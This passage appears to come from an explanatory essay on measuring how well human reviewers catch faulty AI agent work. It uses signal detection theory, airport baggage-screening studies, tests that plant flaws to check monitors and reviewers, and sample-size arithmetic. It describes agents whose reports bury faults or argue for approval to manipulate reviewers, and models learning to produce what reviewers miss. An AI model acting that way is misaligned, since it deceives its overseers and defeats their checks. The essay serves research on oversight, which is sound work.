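Signal detection theory provides one. It separates how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work (sensitivity, or d′) from how much evidence they want before rejecting something (the criterion, or c). A hit means rejecting faulty work, and a false alarm means rejecting sound work:

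d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of work apart. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject work, and a negative c means the reviewer rejects it readily.

The two imaginary courses for code reviewers, one in suspicion and one in finding faults, both raised rejections of faulty changes from 30% to 50%. The formulas tell them apart:

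| | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| After the course in suspicion | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| After the course in finding faults | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. It also addresses perfect scores, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so a reviewer who catches four out of four errors gets 4.5 / 5, or 90%.

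These formulas assume that faulty and sound work vary equally in how suspicious they look. Airport screening suggests that this assumption can be wrong. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked certified screeners to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who became stricter, detection of familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if they had become worse at telling bags with threats from harmless ones, but a measure that allows for unequal variation hardly changed.

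The same caution applies to the course in suspicion. With the adjustment used for the screeners, its sensitivity score would rise slightly, from 0.30 to 0.38, instead of falling. The course in finding faults scores far higher on either measure, so a large improvement shows up whichever formula is used, though a small one may not. Reviewers' confidence ratings help because they show how hits and false alarms would change under a stricter or looser criterion.

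Tests must also account for how rare faults are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, a reviewer who catches most faults in a test where half the programs are faulty will probably catch a smaller share at work, where faults are rarer.

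### Planting errors in real work

Airports test screeners on the job by projecting images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices the image and then gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

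Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the images. About a third contained visible artifacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot clumsy projections could score well without getting better at finding weapons. The hit rate also ignores false alarms, so screeners can raise it by flagging more images.

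Planted errors may lead reviewers to flag more items without making them better at telling errors from correct work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search images for rare targets. In one condition, two people searched every image separately. In the other, one person searched, and extra images with known targets raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. The extra images led to more hits and more false alarms, but the study found no convincing evidence that volunteers became better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Some earlier studies of professional screeners had found an improvement. The volunteers were looking for letters and blurred discs, so the result is weak evidence about code review.

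In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A developer could therefore make reviewers look good at catching errors by planting large ones.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents inside a company and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers. Clinical laboratories in the United States already have to process disguised samples with known results. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably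 overstate how many flaws they would catch otherwise.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests an easier check that requires an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, but no planted faults. Reviewers are not really reviewing the machine's outputs if they never override it even though it is known to make errors.

To measure manipulation in particular, a developer could plant a fault in an agent's work and write two reports on it, one plain and one that buries the fault or argues for approval. Reviewers would be randomly assigned one of the reports. If they catch 60% of such faults with the plain report and 35% with the other, the second report's wording and order reduced detection by 25 percentage points. Repeating the comparison on sound work would show whether the favourable wording also changes how often reviewers wrongly reject it.

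### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a procedure reduces the share of decisions in which reviewers side with the agent from 86%, the figure in the farm trial, to 70%. With a coin deciding the agent's side, that would cut the flip rate from 72 points to 40. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

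The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With 0.86 and 0.70, the formula gives about 102 independent decisions in each group.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people defer more than others. If each reviewer makes four decisions that correlate at 0.3, the number of decisions needed is multiplied by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 194 decisions, or 49 people, while the farm trial had 50 people in total. Detecting a smaller fall, from 86% to 80%, would take about 291 people per group, which is more than most developers could spare from their review teams.

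Scoring individual reviewers is harder still. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Tests of this length can compare procedures across a large group of reviewers, but they are a weak basis for choosing or dismissing one reviewer.

### Resistance to which tactics?

A good score shows resistance only to the tactics in the test. The screeners who caught 79% of the threats they knew from training caught 58% of new ones, with the same false-alarm rate. They missed more because the new items looked different, not because they had become careless. For example, a combat knife of an unfamiliar shape replaced one from the training software.

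With AI, the gap could widen over time, because a model that learns from reviewers' approvals can produce more of whatever they still miss. A developer can get some warning by keeping several tactics out of the reviewers' training course and using them only in tests. It can also pay a red team, or train a model, to look for new ways of getting bad work approved. The resulting score measures resistance only to that opponent, and the developer needs to repeat the test when it changes the model.

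### The AI Security Institute's agenda

AISI's research agenda includes a problem it calls systematic human error, in which a model learns from the preferences of people who rate its outputs but know less than it does. The raters may have help from other AI systems, which also know less than the model. AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules that get good results from imperfect participants.

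Several of its questions are about whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters, pool many raters' views, or let raters talk before they decide. The formula for correlated errors suggests that pooling would reduce scatter but not a shared bias, and that discussion could make errors more alike. Weighting by confidence works only if confident people are right more often. In the farm trial, analysts who followed the agent on every question were about as confident as those who didn't.

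AISI also asks whether more time for reflection is worth getting fewer ratings, and whether people can judge a model's trustworthiness from its tone, as they sometimes can with human experts. For monitors, it calls for trials comparing auditing procedures and for ways to keep people alert. A separate question is how much small changes in the input alter an oversight method's outcome. Order and wording would be natural changes to try.

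The part of the agenda on systematic error assumes that each output has a true quality, discoverable in principle. That holds for code with a security hole, but not for how a farming cooperative should define productivity. Sensitivity is undefined there because neither answer is an error. The flip rate doesn't need a right answer, so it can still show how much of the choice the agent made.
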